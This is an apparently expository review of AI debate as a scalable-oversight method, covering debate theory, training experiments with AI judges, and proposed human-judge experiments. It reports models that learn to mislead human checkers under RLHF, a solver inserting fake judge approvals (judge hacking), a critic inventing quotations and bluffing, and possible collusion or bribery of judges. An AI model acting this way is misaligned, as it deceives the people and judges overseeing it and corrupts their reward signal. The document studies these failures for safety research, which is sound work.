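Real debaters will not reach a Nash equilibrium, so we need to know how they behave when they get close to one. Irving and colleagues hoped that nearly perfect debaters would try to be honest and sometimes miss an argument, but would not set out to mislead. They called this "far from a solid argument" and thought a lot would depend on the judge's instructions. Suppose Alice's answer is right but her explanation skips a step. A judge who mainly rewards good explanations will probably pick her, but one who mainly punishes flaws may pick her opponent, Bob, for pointing out the gap. Bob will then learn to look for gaps whether or not they matter. Kovařík and Carey add that imperfect debaters may invent new kinds of bad argument, and that a strong debater may beat a weak one even when arguing for the wrong answer.

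Training could also cycle between honesty and lying. Alice and Bob both learn to be honest and to expose lies. Once neither of them lies, Bob gets no practice at exposing lies and gradually loses the skill. Alice then tries a lie, and it works for a while. Developers can sometimes prevent this by making the current debaters play against old versions, so that Bob keeps facing liars. This isn't always necessary. The first AlphaGo, a Go program from 2016, used a pool of old opponents, but later versions did not.

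A losing debater also has a reason to gamble. In Go, a player who is behind may start a large, risky fight, because losing by 50 points is no worse than losing by one. Similarly, if only winning counts, Bob should bluff when an honest reply is sure to lose narrowly and a bluff would win a quarter of the time.

Irving and colleagues suggest that the judge give a score between −1 and 1 instead. Suppose the honest reply earns Bob −0.2, while the bluff earns 0.2 when it works and −0.8 when it fails. A bluff that works a quarter of the time now averages −0.55, so honesty is the better choice. This remedy requires more work from the judge, and it only helps if the judge usually sees through the bluff.

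Debaters might also collude if training rewarded both of them whenever both were honest. Nobody has a definition of honesty that a computer could check, so the judge would have to go by whether their accounts looked honest and were consistent with each other. Alice and Bob could then agree on the same lie and both collect the reward. Irving and colleagues therefore keep the game zero-sum, so that Bob always gains by exposing Alice's lies. Kovařík and Carey likewise warn that without zero-sum rewards, debaters gain an incentive to cooperate at the expense of accuracy.

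A debater might also attack the judge or the software instead of arguing. Kovařík and Carey mention bribes and threats, which work as long as the judge believes them, even if the debater could never carry them out. Irving and colleagues thought one short sentence was unlikely to manipulate a person into doing something dangerous. If statements are short, manipulation takes several of them, and the opponent can win by pointing it out. The opponent can also report an attempt to hack the software, but has no reason to if the hack makes both debaters always win, because the game is then no longer zero-sum.

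Finally, debate might produce weaker models. A debater has to know the answer and also defend it, which may use up capacity that another model could spend on finding answers. Developers would then be tempted to use something else. Irving and colleagues had several replies:

- Training a model directly is often impossible without a second network that developers throw away afterwards, so an opponent is not an unusual expense.
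- Looking for objections to your own ideas is a good way to think, so practice at debate might improve the answers.
- People may not want to rely on answers that a model can't explain, even if those answers are often better.

They also worried that human judges would make training slower than in a simulation, where a system never has to wait for a person. Their solution was to train a model to predict human verdicts and let it judge most debates. The debate-training studies described below all use an AI judge, so none directly shows what debaters would learn from human judges.

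### What a model can learn when nobody argues back

The obvious alternative to debate is to train a single model to win people's approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how this affects the people who check the model's work. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward usually comes from a second model trained to imitate people's ratings.

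Wen and colleagues trained two small models, each with seven billion parameters. One answered questions about the long passages in QuALITY and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar answers and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, which resembled how people had checked programs in a pilot study. They then gave 35 freelancers three minutes to check each answer and 10 engineering and computer science students ten minutes to check each program.

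| Task | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialised reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more likely to be correct than before. The reading model had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence, and the programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the tests people tended to try.

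These results are weaker than they look. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code and found that the training program cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models were never given the stories. So the model usually couldn't find the right answer, and its training didn't distinguish true answers from ones that sounded true.

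Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model, using full stories and a newer model that could reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw the reward rise while accuracy fell. They didn't repeat the tests with people or correct the other two experiments. In a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, the original team says that cutting texts short is common in practice, and that it deliberately withheld the stories from the specialised reward model because real raters don't have time to read long documents.

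Wen and colleagues' study therefore shows that training can make models misleading when the source of the reward can't check the facts, not that ordinary training on human ratings usually does. Debate is meant for cases where the judge can't check the facts, but it also assumes that the debaters know more than the judge, and this model mostly didn't.

### The first gains from debate training

In 2023, Anthropic reported an attempt to train debaters that did not make judges significantly more accurate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael were the first to find an improvement, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). They also used QuALITY, but the judge saw only the passages the debaters quoted. One debater defended the right answer and the other the most tempting wrong one.

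Arnesen and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3 with eight billion parameters to debate, first on transcripts of human and GPT-4 debaters and then through self-play. At each turn in self-play, the model wrote two alternative speeches. They continued the debate from each and trained the model towards the speech that left the judge more confident in the model's side. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, which they had trained on human verdicts because the original agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time.

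Debate training raised the model's estimated chance of beating an average version of itself from 31% to 67%. On 433 test questions, the judge was four percentage points more accurate after debates between fully trained debaters than after debates between the starting models. Training a consultant made it more convincing but didn't make the judge more accurate.

The two kinds of training also changed how the models argued. The trained debater quoted almost twice as much of the story as before. The trained consultant quoted less, though this trend was barely significant, and 98% of the quotations in its second speech repeated those in its first. Arnesen and colleagues then tested the models with a judge they had not been trained with, an untrained GPT-4o. Debaters that did better with the original judge also tended to do better with the new one, with a correlation of 0.98. For consultants the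 correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had learned tricks that worked specifically on the original judge.

The evidence that the debaters learned to refute each other is weaker. Averaged over all stages of training, judge accuracy was 77% for debate and 68% for a single consultant. But accuracy was 75% when the judge read two consultants who argued for different answers without seeing each other's speeches. Judges were also as accurate in debates with one speech per debater, which leave no chance to reply, as in debates with two. Most of the benefit seems to have come from reading both sides.

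This experiment also can't show whether debate training makes a model honest. The experimenters assigned the sides, so the model practised defending wrong answers as often as right ones. A better test would let the model choose its own answer and check whether training makes it more likely to choose a correct one.

### Google DeepMind's experiment

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran such a test at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. Working alone, the judge solved about 67% of the problems set aside for testing. The model in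 training began slightly below this level and soon passed it.

The experiment compared three sources of reward:

- **The judge alone.** Alice writes a solution, and the judge decides whether her final answer is right.
- **Debate.** Alice writes a solution, Bob criticises it, and the judge reads both. The same model plays Alice and Bob. The judge votes eight times, Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob gets the rest.
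- **The true answer.** A program rewards Alice if her final answer matches the answer key. This shows roughly how well training could work with perfect supervision.

| Source of reward | Highest accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| True answer | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the true answer, or 2.1 points out of 4.7. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is higher than that of the judge alone, but they say this figure is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The comparison also uses only three training runs with the judge alone, four with debate and one with the true answer.

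The difference after the peak is more important. With the judge alone, accuracy then fell although the reward kept rising, while with debate, accuracy stayed near its peak. On a task without an answer key, developers couldn't see when accuracy began to fall, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

With no opponent, Alice learned judge hacking, or winning the judge's approval by exploiting its weaknesses rather than by being right. She inserted fake remarks from the judge or Bob approving her solution. She did this in about 90% of her solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. In debate, Alice didn't learn judge hacking, though she still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

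Kenton and colleagues also tried to reduce judge hacking without an opponent by making solutions easier to inspect, but this wasn't enough. Showing the judge two solutions to compare made hacking start sooner. Requiring Alice to write in short numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy and made the later decline worse.

### What the experiment says about the old worries

Kenton and colleagues looked for the cycles that Irving and colleagues feared by testing each version of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob, and vice versa. Both improved at first, but Bob stopped making clear progress after about a quarter of the training and Alice after about 40%. Neither showed clear signs of forgetting an old skill and relearning it. This is encouraging, but the comparison covered only nearby versions, so it could have missed a slow cycle. Bob also had plenty of wrong solutions to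 practice on, because Alice never became accurate enough to make them rare.

Training with debate produced a stronger model than training with the judge alone, but a weaker one than training with the answer key. The comparison with the judge alone matters more, since nobody needs debate where an answer key exists. However, debate training was slower, because half of the training examples went to Bob, and Kenton and colleagues had to cut the learning rate (the size of each training update) to a quarter to keep the two players stable.

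They also tested whether training would correct a model that began by trying to mislead. They instructed Alice to give wrong answers, and at first she did, sometimes revealing the instruction with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". After enough training, she ignored the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as before, probably because solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a deliberate mistake. This is a mild test because a model can drop an instruction more easily than an aim it acquired in earlier training, and Alice had no reason to hide the instruction until training was over.

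The experiment also doesn't rule out collusion. In a blog post that shares the paper's title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton say that debate gives an accurate signal only if both models try as hard as they can to win. Models that were already misaligned could easily cooperate to fool the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton rely on starting with models that don't collude, and on training that gives each model an immediate reason not to start. They suggest that developers who want to use debate to catch a model they already distrust should first train it for debate. That helps only if the model doesn't already cooperate with its copies when training begins.

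### The critic who shouts

Bob behaved much worse than Alice. In the main experiment, he found real gaps in her solutions, but he also quibbled over the wording of the problems, for example by asking whether a number had to be real or could be complex. His instructions were to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training, but later he rarely conceded, because conceding earned him no reward. He behaved the same way under a second set of instructions, which were to make the strongest case against Alice.

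Kenton and colleagues obtained their results only after limiting the length of Bob's visible critiques. They tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words and reduced his reward when he exceeded them. He could still reason privately at any length. In preliminary runs without a limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques, exploited the judge's preference for length, and soon won almost every debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. Even with the limit, Bob used bold type and capital letters and insisted that Alice's solutions contained a catastrophic flaw.

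Kenton and colleagues think that players trained to debate will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They acknowledge that the restriction has a drawback, since a subtle mistake may take more than 150 words to explain. Carro and colleagues' October 2026 review of this research also lists judge exploitation as an unsolved problem.

Bob has an advantage because he sees Alice's solution before he writes, while Alice has to prepare for every possible criticism. Irving and colleagues had foreseen that speaking order might favour one side. They suggested that debaters speak at the same time, that each pair debate twice with the order reversed, or that the disadvantaged side receive a few free points, as the second player does in Go. Limiting Bob's word count is a cruder way to offset his advantage.

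The problem was worse with a weaker judge. In one set of runs, Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its reply to fewer than 50 words, so it could hardly solve the problems itself. Bob now mostly bluffed, making up quotations from Alice's solution or falsely accusing her of misreading the question, and the judge often believed him. Grading his reward by the share of the votes did not deter him because the bluffs worked.

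Letting Alice reply to Bob helped when the judge was weakened but made no difference with the normal judge. With the weakened judge, both accuracy and the quality of the verdicts held up best when Alice could reply, less well when Bob had the last word, and worst when Bob took no part. The extra turn brought Alice close to the accuracy she had reached under the normal judge. However, her replies were not models of good argument, as she too used capital letters and accused Bob of various failings.

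### Better answers, worse verdicts

A July 2026 study of debate training on competition mathematics found a sharper split between the two debaters. Both were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open model with 30 billion parameters, and the main judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The problems came from the two hardest levels of MATH, an older collection of competition questions. As in the DeepMind study, one debater proposed a solution and the other attacked it. The researchers compared this method with training on the judge's verdict alone and with training on true answers.

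Alice's solutions improved under every method. With the weak judge, debate worked better than the judge alone but worse than true answers. When the judge was a copy of the debaters' model, all the methods gave about the same results, probably because this judge could tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start.

Meanwhile, the weak judge's verdicts got much worse. In the version with four statements, the decline began after about 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. Bob had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. He had also learned to say in his first critique that a solution seemed correct, and then to attack it in his final statement, when Alice could no longer reply. The same tactics also misled the stronger judge, but more slowly and less.

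Training compared Alice's attempts at the same problem with one another, which is why she improved even while the judge was rejecting her correct answers. Suppose the judge accepts only 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones. A correct solution is still five times as likely to be rewarded as a wrong one, so Alice does best by being correct. If Bob became so persuasive that the judge rejected everything, this difference would disappear and she would have nothing to learn from. That may be what happened in DeepMind's runs without a word limit.

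The July results are preliminary. The published curves come from one random seed, without repeat runs to show how much chance affected them. The researchers also spent more effort on the instructions for debate than on those for the comparison. Kenton and colleagues note that, unlike in their own study, the Qwen model could already solve most of the problems. They think this is why the July team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, or several hundred words. Part of the improvement could therefore come from learning to work within this limit. The July team suggested penalising Bob when Alice can show that a criticism is spurious, or having both debaters make their final statements at the same time. The team did not know whether these changes would make the protocol reliable or whether Bob would find another trick.

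### Does the critic need training at all?

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment used a method that doesn't change the models to test whether Alice benefits from an opponent who improves along with her. For each problem, the group had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique, which came to more than 50,000 pieces of text and cost about $500.

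The group then imitated training with a selection method called best-of-N. To imitate a slightly trained Alice, it calculated what would happen if she drew ten of her 50 solutions at random, with repeats allowed, and kept the one that did best with the judge. She would end up with one of the judge's five favourite solutions 65% of the time, compared with 10% for a single random draw. The group could strengthen Bob in the same way, by favouring the critiques that did Alice the most damage, so it could improve either debater without changing the other.

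The tests covered 28 problems from LiveCodeBench (programming), ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) and miniF2F (mathematical proofs in Lean). The main judge was Qwen3.6-35B, which had to give its verdict in a single token without reasoning first. Other judges and debaters gave broadly similar results.

When the group selected solutions by the judge's opinion alone, accuracy rose by about 20 points on the visual puzzles but fell on the programming problems, even as Alice won more often. Adding a critic prevented this decline. A rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles but lowered it on the Lean proofs. To check that the benefit didn't come just from writing more text, the group gave Alice an equal amount of extra thinking instead. Debate still did better than extra thinking on programming and puzzles, but worse on the proofs. So deeper debates were more robust against judge hacking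 in most of these tests, but not all.

Strengthening Bob made no clear difference. An ordinary critic, given only instructions, protected Alice's accuracy about as well as a selected one.

This seems to contradict the DeepMind study. In its preliminary runs, Alice did no better with a critic who didn't learn alongside her than with no critic, and Kenton and colleagues concluded that the two have to train together. The amount of pressure on Alice may explain the difference. In the Arcadia study, she chose among a few answers to one problem. In reinforcement learning, she can discover a trick that works on every problem and improve it over thousands of attempts, and a critic who doesn't learn may never expose it. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of their problems, skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems more easily than skill at mathematics did. Best-of-N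 can't reproduce this carryover because it treats each problem separately.

Arcadia Alignment calls the result inconclusive. Its estimates became noisier as it selected more strongly, so it could have missed a small benefit. Its debaters also could not reason in private. Bob often listed several supposed mistakes, withdrew them, and then found a real one. By then, the judge had little reason to believe him. A critic who could think first might gain more from practice.

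### Does it matter if the critic lies?

Brown-Cohen and Kenton say that Bob's dishonesty mostly doesn't matter, because developers keep only Alice's first answer after training. They compare Bob to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as he can whether or not his client is guilty. In their view, Bob may even lie, as long as the pressure makes Alice's answers correct. The 2026 studies give this view some support, because Alice became more accurate while Bob behaved badly.

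But the studies also suggest that debate training works only while the judge has another way to find the truth. DeepMind's normal judge could work through the mathematics step by step, and Bob's quibbles rarely won him a majority of the votes. The weakened judge couldn't do this, and it believed quotations he had invented. A judge of work beyond its own ability is more like the weakened judge. On questions of value or open-ended research, it may also have no calculation to check, and Kenton and colleagues expect sound arguments to be harder to tell from merely plausible ones there.

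A Bob who relies on rhetoric may also stop being useful as a critic. If capital letters win as many votes as a careful explanation, training gives him little incentive to look for the mistake. The DeepMind team instead tried using the answer key to reward Bob for leading the judge to the correct verdict, but he learned only slowly. He learned to classify solutions reasonably well when they rewarded him for doing that himself. He could often tell whether Alice was right, but he had trouble convincing the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton themselves say that Bob's tactics don't inspire confidence.

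These experiments also dropped a safeguard of the original game, in which nobody has to defend a wrong answer. In the newer protocols, Bob has to attack Alice's solution even when it is correct. His dishonesty therefore partly results from the rules and is weaker evidence of how debaters would behave in the 2018 game. That game has its own problem, though, because when the July team let both debaters propose solutions, the two often gave essentially the same one and then either agreed or argued about trivial details.

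Another concern is that the same model plays both Alice and Bob. Brown-Cohen and Kenton want accurate rewards mainly because they fear that a model rewarded for one kind of bad behaviour, such as tampering with the tests for its code, may become more willing to misbehave in general. Rewarding a model for inventing quotations when it plays Bob could have the same effect. Kenton and colleagues mention that separate models would avoid interference between the two roles but need twice the memory. The researchers measured whether Alice's final answers were correct, but not whether training made the model more or less truthful outside debates. Developers could test this by asking the model ordinary questions before and after training, including some where a false answer would please the user.

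## What human experiments were first proposed, and what makes one informative?

The debate-training studies all used AI judges, so they don't measure how well people would judge debates. When Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, nobody could have run such studies in ordinary language because language models were too weak to argue. But researchers could start testing human judges straight away by having people play the AI debaters.

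Irving and Askell, in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, proposed debates in which people play both debaters and the judge. They compare this to the "Wizard of Oz" technique, in which designers try out a planned computer system by having a person produce its responses, except that everyone in the debates would know the debaters were people. Psychologists or economists could run such experiments without knowing any machine learning. Irving and Askell also expected the results to stay useful even if the algorithms changed, because people would not.

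Each experiment asks whether, for a given task and judge, the winning strategy is an honest one.

### Why one debater has to lie

In the original game, debaters choose their own answers and may both tell the truth. Irving and colleagues point out that people might do this because they prefer to be honest. The judge would then pick a true answer every time, and the experimenters would not learn whether a lie could have won. The experimenters therefore choose one debater at random to defend a wrong answer.

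If the honest debater can beat any dishonest one, honesty is the best strategy, and an AI system trained to play the game perfectly would become honest. An experiment can't show that the honest debater would beat every dishonest one, because it only tests the lies its participants think of.

### Hidden information in place of superior ability

The debaters also need an advantage over the judge. In 2018, AI systems were worse than people at most tasks, so experimenters couldn't use debaters who reasoned better than the judge. Irving and colleagues suggested replacing "thinks better" with "knows more" by giving the debaters information that the judge can't see and limiting how much of it they can pass on.

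The substitution leaves a lot untested. A judge who can't see a photograph of a cat can still understand anything the debaters reveal about it. But a judge who knows no category theory could read an entire disputed proof and still be unable to say who was right.

Hidden information also makes the honest debater's job easier. A debater who can see the photograph can tell which of the opponent's claims are false, so obfuscated arguments are unlikely to come up. If the debaters disagree about what the photograph contains, one of them can reveal part of it, but there may be nothing comparable to reveal when they disagree about whether a conclusion follows from its premises.

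Success in such an experiment is therefore good evidence about work that is too large for the judge to read, but much weaker evidence about work the judge can't understand. Researchers have found it harder to test a capability gap, though OpenAI's physics debates had one. *NYU code debates update postmortem* describes a later project in which people with no programming experience judged arguments about what a piece of code would output. The researchers dropped that design after two pilots. Carro and colleagues have since had non-experts judge debates between copies of a strong AI model, without hiding a text from the judges.

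### One pixel, one word

The simplest proposal is a debate about whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog.

1. The experimenters pick a photograph at random and show it to both debaters but not to the judge.
2. They choose one debater at random to lie about the animal.
3. The debaters talk to the judge and can draw rectangles on the photograph. The judge sees the rectangles on a blank background.
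4. Each debater may reveal one pixel during the debate. Anything else they say may be false, but the pixel is always genuine.
5. The judge decides who is telling the truth.

Suppose the photograph shows a cat. Alice draws a small, thin rectangle and says that the cat's green eye is in the middle of it. Bob, who has to argue that the animal is a dog, says it is playing in the grass and the green thing is a blade of grass. Alice replies that a blade of grass would also make the top or bottom of the rectangle green. If Bob insists that the top is green, Alice can reveal a pixel there and win.

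Even with a one-pixel limit, the debaters can establish the colours of many pixels without revealing them. If Alice falsely says that a pixel is green, Bob can win by revealing it. If he doesn't, the judge can assume that it is green. The debaters can also narrow a dispute about a larger area, as in the prime-counting game. If each exchange halves the area, 20 exchanges are enough to get from a million pixels to one.

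OpenAI built a website for these debates, and its staff played the game informally. Irving and colleagues reported that the honest debater usually won and that lying was extremely difficult once everyone knew how to play. A year later, Irving and Askell were more cautious, because they couldn't tell whether the honest debaters won because of how debate works or because people find it hard to make up a detailed lie on the spot.

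Irving and colleagues briefly suggest a similar game with a hidden Wikipedia page, of which only one word can be revealed. Suppose the question is whether a certain river flows north. Bob says the page describes it as flowing south, and Alice reveals that the word in that sentence is "north". This version would extend the test from pictures to language, but it would also give the dishonest debater more ways to mislead. For example, the debater could reveal a word that is really on the page but comes from a sentence about where the river flowed in the last ice age.

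### Two experts and a layperson

For a more realistic test, Irving and Askell suggest having two experts on a subject debate in front of a judge who knows little about it. The experimenters choose a question whose answer the experts agree on, assign one expert to argue for a wrong answer, and decide which facts the judge may check. For example, they might allow the debaters to quote a sentence from Wikipedia. The subject could be a science, football, or the customs of a particular town.

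OpenAI staff tried a few of these debates on theoretical computer science. One was about whether two classes of problems, P and BPP, are probably equal. P contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. BPP is the same, except that the program may toss coins, as long as it is right at least two-thirds of the time. Running it repeatedly and taking a majority vote makes a mistake very unlikely. Most theorists believe that coin tosses don't let fast programs solve any more problems, which would make the two classes equal.

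In this debate, the lay judge misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The debaters had tried to write a complete transcript with very little input from the judge and then show it to several other laypeople, so nobody corrected the misunderstanding. Irving and Askell concluded that the structure of a debate matters a great deal.

In the next debate, the judge could ask questions at any time. The topic was how quickly a quantum computer can solve Boolean satisfiability. The problem is to find out whether any setting of a circuit's N on-off inputs makes its output true. The dishonest debater said about N² steps are enough, which is 10,000 steps for 100 inputs. The honest debater said the number of steps probably grows exponentially. Grover's algorithm, a well-known quantum method, takes about 2^(N/2) steps, or roughly a million billion for 100 inputs.

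The dishonest debater claimed that another real method, Shor's algorithm, solves the problem quickly, and gave a vague description of how. The honest debater was sure this was wrong, but admitted they would have to work through the calculation to know exactly what to dispute. Barnes and Christiano later found the same difficulty in the physics debates. Here, the honest debater got around it by asking for details until the opponent gave a specific rule.

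In quantum mechanics, each possible state has an amplitude, and the square of its size is the probability of finding the system in that state. The dishonest debater's rule took a small amount away from one amplitude and added the same amount to another. The honest debater then quoted a sentence from Wikipedia that the probabilities must add up to one, a requirement the rule can break. For example, if the amplitudes are 0.8 and 0.6, their squares are 0.64 and 0.36, which add up to one. If the rule moves 0.1 from the first to the second, both become 0.7, and the squares add up to only 0.98.

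The dishonest debater replied that a measurement after each step corrects the total. The honest debater answered that the law must also hold before the measurement, and the debate then reached its limit of 3,000 words. The judge had said at one point that much of the discussion was too advanced for them, but this judge and several people who read the finished transcript all picked the honest debater.

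Irving and Askell publish the transcript as an illustration and say it shouldn't count as data. The question has no proven answer, so the experimenters had to rely partly on expert opinion to decide who was right. In a 2018 talk about this work, Askell said that people seemed to change their minds in the right direction but that there wasn't enough data to be sure.

### Debates about questions that invite bias

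Irving and colleagues wanted experiments on questions that people tend to answer in a biased way. Few people have strong feelings about quantum algorithms, so even if the honest debater wins debates about them, a debate might not change anyone's mind about a moral question.

One of the proposed experiments would build on a study of racial discrimination in hiring. *Employers' Replies to Racial Names* (2003), from the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes how Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. Half of the résumés had names common among African Americans, and the other half had white-sounding names. Résumés with white-sounding names got one reply for about every 10 sent, compared with one for about every 15 for the others.

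Irving and Askell suggest adding a few steps of debate to the decision whether to call a job applicant back. Some judges would decide after reading only the résumé, and others after a debate about it. The experimenters would then check whether the applicant's name mattered less to the second group. They wouldn't need to know which applicants deserved an interview, because most people would agree that the decision shouldn't depend on the name.

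A debater who openly objected to a name would sound racist and would probably lose. A skilled one might appeal to the same prejudice without mentioning race. In the original study, applicants with addresses in wealthier or whiter neighbourhoods got more replies, so the debater could say that an applicant lives in the wrong part of town for the job. Irving and Askell mention coded racial language as something an AI system might learn to use. The experiment would therefore have to include debaters who try to exploit the bias. Unlike in the original study, the judges would know they were being studied, and might hide their prejudice even without a debate.

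Another proposal uses choices between gambles. For example, would you rather have $2 for certain, or a gamble that pays $1 40% of the time and $3 otherwise? The gamble pays $2.20 on average. Choosing the $2 isn't necessarily a mistake, since you may not like risk, but some patterns of choice are hard to defend. Many people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second choice is the same as the first with all the probabilities divided by four. *From Anomalies to Forecasts* describes a family of gambles that reproduces 14 such effects, so experimenters could generate as many new questions as they liked.

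This design is weak because the honest debater might settle the question with one line of arithmetic. The dishonest debater would then have no chance, and the experiment would show only that people can follow simple multiplication.

Irving and colleagues also suggest comparing debates of different lengths on questions that people tend to get wrong when they answer alone. In a one-step debate, the judge reads a single statement. A second step adds the opponent's reply, and a third adds an answer to that reply. If debate corrects bias, judges' answers should become less biased as debates get longer. Experimenters would need to vary which side speaks last, because otherwise they might mistake the advantage of the last word for an effect of length. The questions could involve résumés, gambles or anything else where bias can be measured. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025)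 later took a related approach by recruiting judges with opposing views about COVID-19.

### Nine criteria for a good task

Irving and Askell list nine things to look for in a task:

1. The experimenters know the true answer, so they can tell whether the judge got it right.
2. A false answer is plausible. If the question is whether it is raining and the judge can look out of the window, honesty wins for an uninteresting reason.
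3. The debaters know more than the judge. Otherwise, the experimenters might as well ask the judge directly.
4. A complete argument is too long for the debate. If one debater can write out a full proof, it doesn't matter what the other one says.
5. The judge can check some of the facts.
6. Nothing in the debaters' behaviour gives away who is lying.
7. There are enough questions, judges and debaters to get statistically reliable results.
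8. The task tests a known bias (optional).
9. The task resembles what people will want AI systems to do, such as science, mathematics or ethics (ideally).

In her talk, Askell counted the first, second, third, fifth and sixth features as essential and a large enough sample as nice to have.

Irving and Askell discuss how well the pixel and expert designs meet these criteria, but say less about the résumé test. That test does badly on the third and fourth criteria because the judge can read everything the debaters can and a résumé is short.

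| Criterion | Cat or dog, one pixel | Experts and a layperson | Résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Known answer | Yes | Approximately, where experts agree | Partly: the name shouldn't matter |
| 2. Plausible false answer | Yes | Depends on the question and the liar | Yes |
| 3. Debaters know more | Yes, because they see the photograph | Yes | No, unless they get extra information |
| 4. Argument longer than debate | Yes | Usually | Doubtful |
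| 5. Checkable facts | One pixel per debater | Approved quotations | The résumé itself |
| 6. No signs of lying | No: the judge can easily force them | Partly, if judges read transcripts | Probably, if the debate is in writing |
| 7. Enough data | Unlimited photographs | Experts are scarce and expensive | Easy to write, but needs many judges |
| 8. Known bias | No | With a suitable subject | Yes |
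| 9. Realistic | No | Yes | Yes, though judges know it is a study |

Some of the criteria conflict. A question has to be easy enough that experts agree on the answer and hard enough that a layperson can't guess it. Experts who know that much are hard to recruit in large numbers. Irving and Askell suggest starting with artificial tasks and moving towards realistic ones, and using several experiments to cover what a single one can't. They warn that separate experiments could miss problems that arise only in combination. For example, a judge might follow a technical argument and set aside a prejudice when someone points it out, but fail when a technical argument supports the prejudice.

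### Signs of lying that only people show

A judge in the pixel game can easily ruin the experiment by asking each debater to spend 15 seconds naming as many details of the photograph as possible. The honest debater can read them off the picture, but the dishonest one has to invent consistent details about an animal that isn't there, at the same speed. The judge will usually pick the right debater, but this method wouldn't work against an AI system that can invent details as fast as it can report them. Irving and colleagues usually limited how quickly the judge could ask for information, to make the game fair to the liar.

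*Telling Lies* (Williams, Bott and colleagues, 2013) measured this difference in speed by having people either name the colour of a square or lie about it. Lying took longer, and the delay was greater when people were told to lie than when they chose to, and when they had several possible lies to choose from. A dishonest debater faces both disadvantages, because the experimenters assign the lie and there are many ways to tell it.

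Without special techniques, people are poor at noticing lies. *In their own words*, an article about victims of fraud, cites an analysis of 206 studies in which 24,483 judges correctly told lies from truths only 54% of the time. So a nervous voice may not reveal much in a debate. Timing and fluency are a greater concern, because a judge can pressure both debaters and compare them.

The obvious solution is to have judges read a transcript after the debate, but then they can't ask questions, which would bring back the problem in the debate about P and BPP. In the quantum debate, OpenAI compromised by letting one judge ask questions and showing the transcript to others. That doesn't completely solve the problem, because the first judge's questions may have put the liar under pressure that still shows in the transcript. Michael and colleagues later kept the judge involved but showed the debaters'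 latest speeches only once both had finished writing, so that the judge couldn't see who took longer.

### Weak liars make honesty look strong

Even if nothing gives the dishonest debater away, they may not be good at lying. Experts spend their careers trying to explain things correctly, and few have practised building a consistent false account. If the dishonest debater loses, the experimenters may conclude that the judge can recognise the truth, when a better liar would have won.

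A high average win rate for honest debaters can hide a dishonest strategy that usually wins. Suppose an experiment has ten dishonest debaters who take part equally often. Nine use ordinary strategies and lose 85% of their debates, while the tenth has found a trick that wins 60% of the time. The honest side wins 80.5% of the debates overall, but an AI system trained to win would learn the tenth debater's trick, and the honest side would then win only 40% of the time. The result for the best dishonest debaters is therefore more informative than the average, although experimenters would have to confirm it with new debates, because the best of ten records may be partly luck.

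Irving and Askell suggest training the debaters, letting them practise against one another and keeping those who win most often before measuring how well people judge. Experiments then become slow and expensive, since a new task may require new debaters or more training. Some doubt also remains, because nobody can show that a better lie doesn't exist. Michael and colleagues reduced the problem by recruiting members of a university debate team.

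Irving and Askell worry more about experiments that wrongly show that debate works than about ones that wrongly show it fails, and weak liars cause the first kind of error. They suggest that comparisons between protocols may be more trustworthy than absolute figures. Judges who are right 90% of the time in an experiment may do much worse with future AI debaters, but a protocol that reliably beats another with human debaters may still be the better one with AI debaters. Comparisons could also mislead, for instance if one protocol has a loophole that only a very skilled liar would find.

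### Seven questions about judges

Beyond asking whether debate works for a particular judge, Irving and Askell list seven questions that social scientists could help to answer.

1. **How good are people at judging without any training?** The debaters won't be average, even if the judge is, because training will adapt them to the judge's weaknesses.
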